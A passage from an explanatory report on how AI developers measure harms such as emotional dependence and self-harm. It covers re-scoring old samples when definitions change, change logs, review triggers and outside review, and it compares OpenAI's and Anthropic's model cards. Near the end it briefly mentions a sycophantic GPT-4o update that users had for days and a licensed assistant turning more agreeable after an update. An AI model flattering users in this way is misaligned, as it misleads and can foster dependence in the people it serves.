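The first bracket is the effect of the definition, and the second is the change in behavior. In this example, they are 0.15 and 0 percentage points. If re-scoring the 2025 sample had given 0.20 percent instead, the definition would account for 0.05 points of the increase and the change in behavior for the other 0.10.

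A narrower definition makes harm appear to fall even if it hasn't, and a company has more reason to advertise an apparent fall than an apparent rise. Changing the detector can also raise or lower the measured rate, even if the definition stays the same. The company should therefore use the same detector in every cell, or re-score the old sample with the new detector.

The sample has to be large because the pattern is rare. Among 10,000 users, about 15 would meet the old definition, and chance alone could easily raise or lower that number by seven.

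Keeping the sampled conversations raises a privacy problem. OpenAI kept only the labels from its 2025 study of emotional use, so nobody can apply a later definition to those conversations. China's rules let users delete their chat histories. If the most attached users are the most likely to delete theirs, the old sample will show less dependence each year.

A company that can't keep old conversations can apply both the old and new definitions to new conversations for a few months when it switches. This shows how much the new definition raises the rate, so readers can adjust earlier figures. The adjustment assumes that the rates under the two definitions would have differed by the same proportion in the past.

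OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods and as its users changed, and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. A reader who sees a new figure will still need to know whether the definitions, the methods or the users changed.

Test scores have the same problem, and the model being tested can also change. OpenAI notes in the GPT-6 Astra card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the new card can therefore differ from the one published when that model launched because OpenAI changed the test, the grader or the model.

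### What a sound review needs

Each category needs a named person or team to decide when its definition changes and take responsibility for the result. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the decision to launch it. Chinese regulators can summon a provider's legal representative or principal officer if they find a significant safety risk, so providers have a reason to decide in advance who is responsible.

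The company should also decide beforehand what will trigger a review. China's list of occasions for a safety assessment would be a reasonable start, since a new feature or a large increase in users can change which harms are likely. For long-term use, the company could also hold a review when it introduces memory, when it receives a serious complaint, and on a fixed date each year. The fixed date matters most for dependence, which may never produce an incident that anyone notices.

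Outside experts can object to a definition that favors the company. They are most useful if they review the definition before the scores are known, because once they are, everyone can tell which version makes the product look better.

A change log should record what changed, when and why. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log. Its entry for September 22, 2026, for example, records that OpenAI corrected the scores on a health test because it had set the test up wrongly. Without the entry, someone who had saved the earlier scores might have thought the model had changed.

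Anthropic's September card shows both good and poor practice. For one cybersecurity test, the company lists each change: it removed two tasks, added seven, improved the test's isolation and auditing, upgraded a grader and standardized the number of runs. It then retested four models. In its results on suicide and self-harm, the company says only that scores for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates", so a reader can't tell whether the test became harder or easier.

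Of the five elements, only re-scoring old data shows how much a change mattered. When OpenAI created its emotional reliance and mental health tests in 2025, it also ran them on the August model, which it had already launched. Without those scores, readers would have had no baseline for the October update.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Not named in the October 2025 announcement | Not named; the card credits "internal policy experts" |
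| Triggers for review | Says it will keep measuring and refining, but gives no date or threshold | Refers to routine updates, but gives no date or threshold |
| Outside experts | Yes, clinicians reviewed the definitions | Internal experts reviewed the mental health results; outside testers worked on cybersecurity |
| Change log | Yes, for the GPT-6 Astra card, but no entry concerns emotional reliance | Itemized for some tests, but not for suicide and self-harm |
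| Re-scored old data | Yes for models; no re-scored estimate of how many users are attached | Yes for models |

California's law will make some unannounced changes visible. Operators must publish details of their crisis procedures online. The law doesn't require them to keep old versions, but their yearly reports will describe the procedures again. From 2028, if the state posts these descriptions in full, anyone will be able to compare one year's with the last. The comparison will cover suicide and self-harm but not dependence.

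Smaller deployers have another reason to review their categories. The owner of Nora's meditation app licenses its model, so an update from the developer could make the assistant warmer or more agreeable overnight. The owner could keep a few hundred test conversations, rerun them after each update and have the same people score the replies under the same definitions. It should do this before users get the new version, because OpenAI's users had the sycophantic GPT-4o for several days before the company finished withdrawing it.
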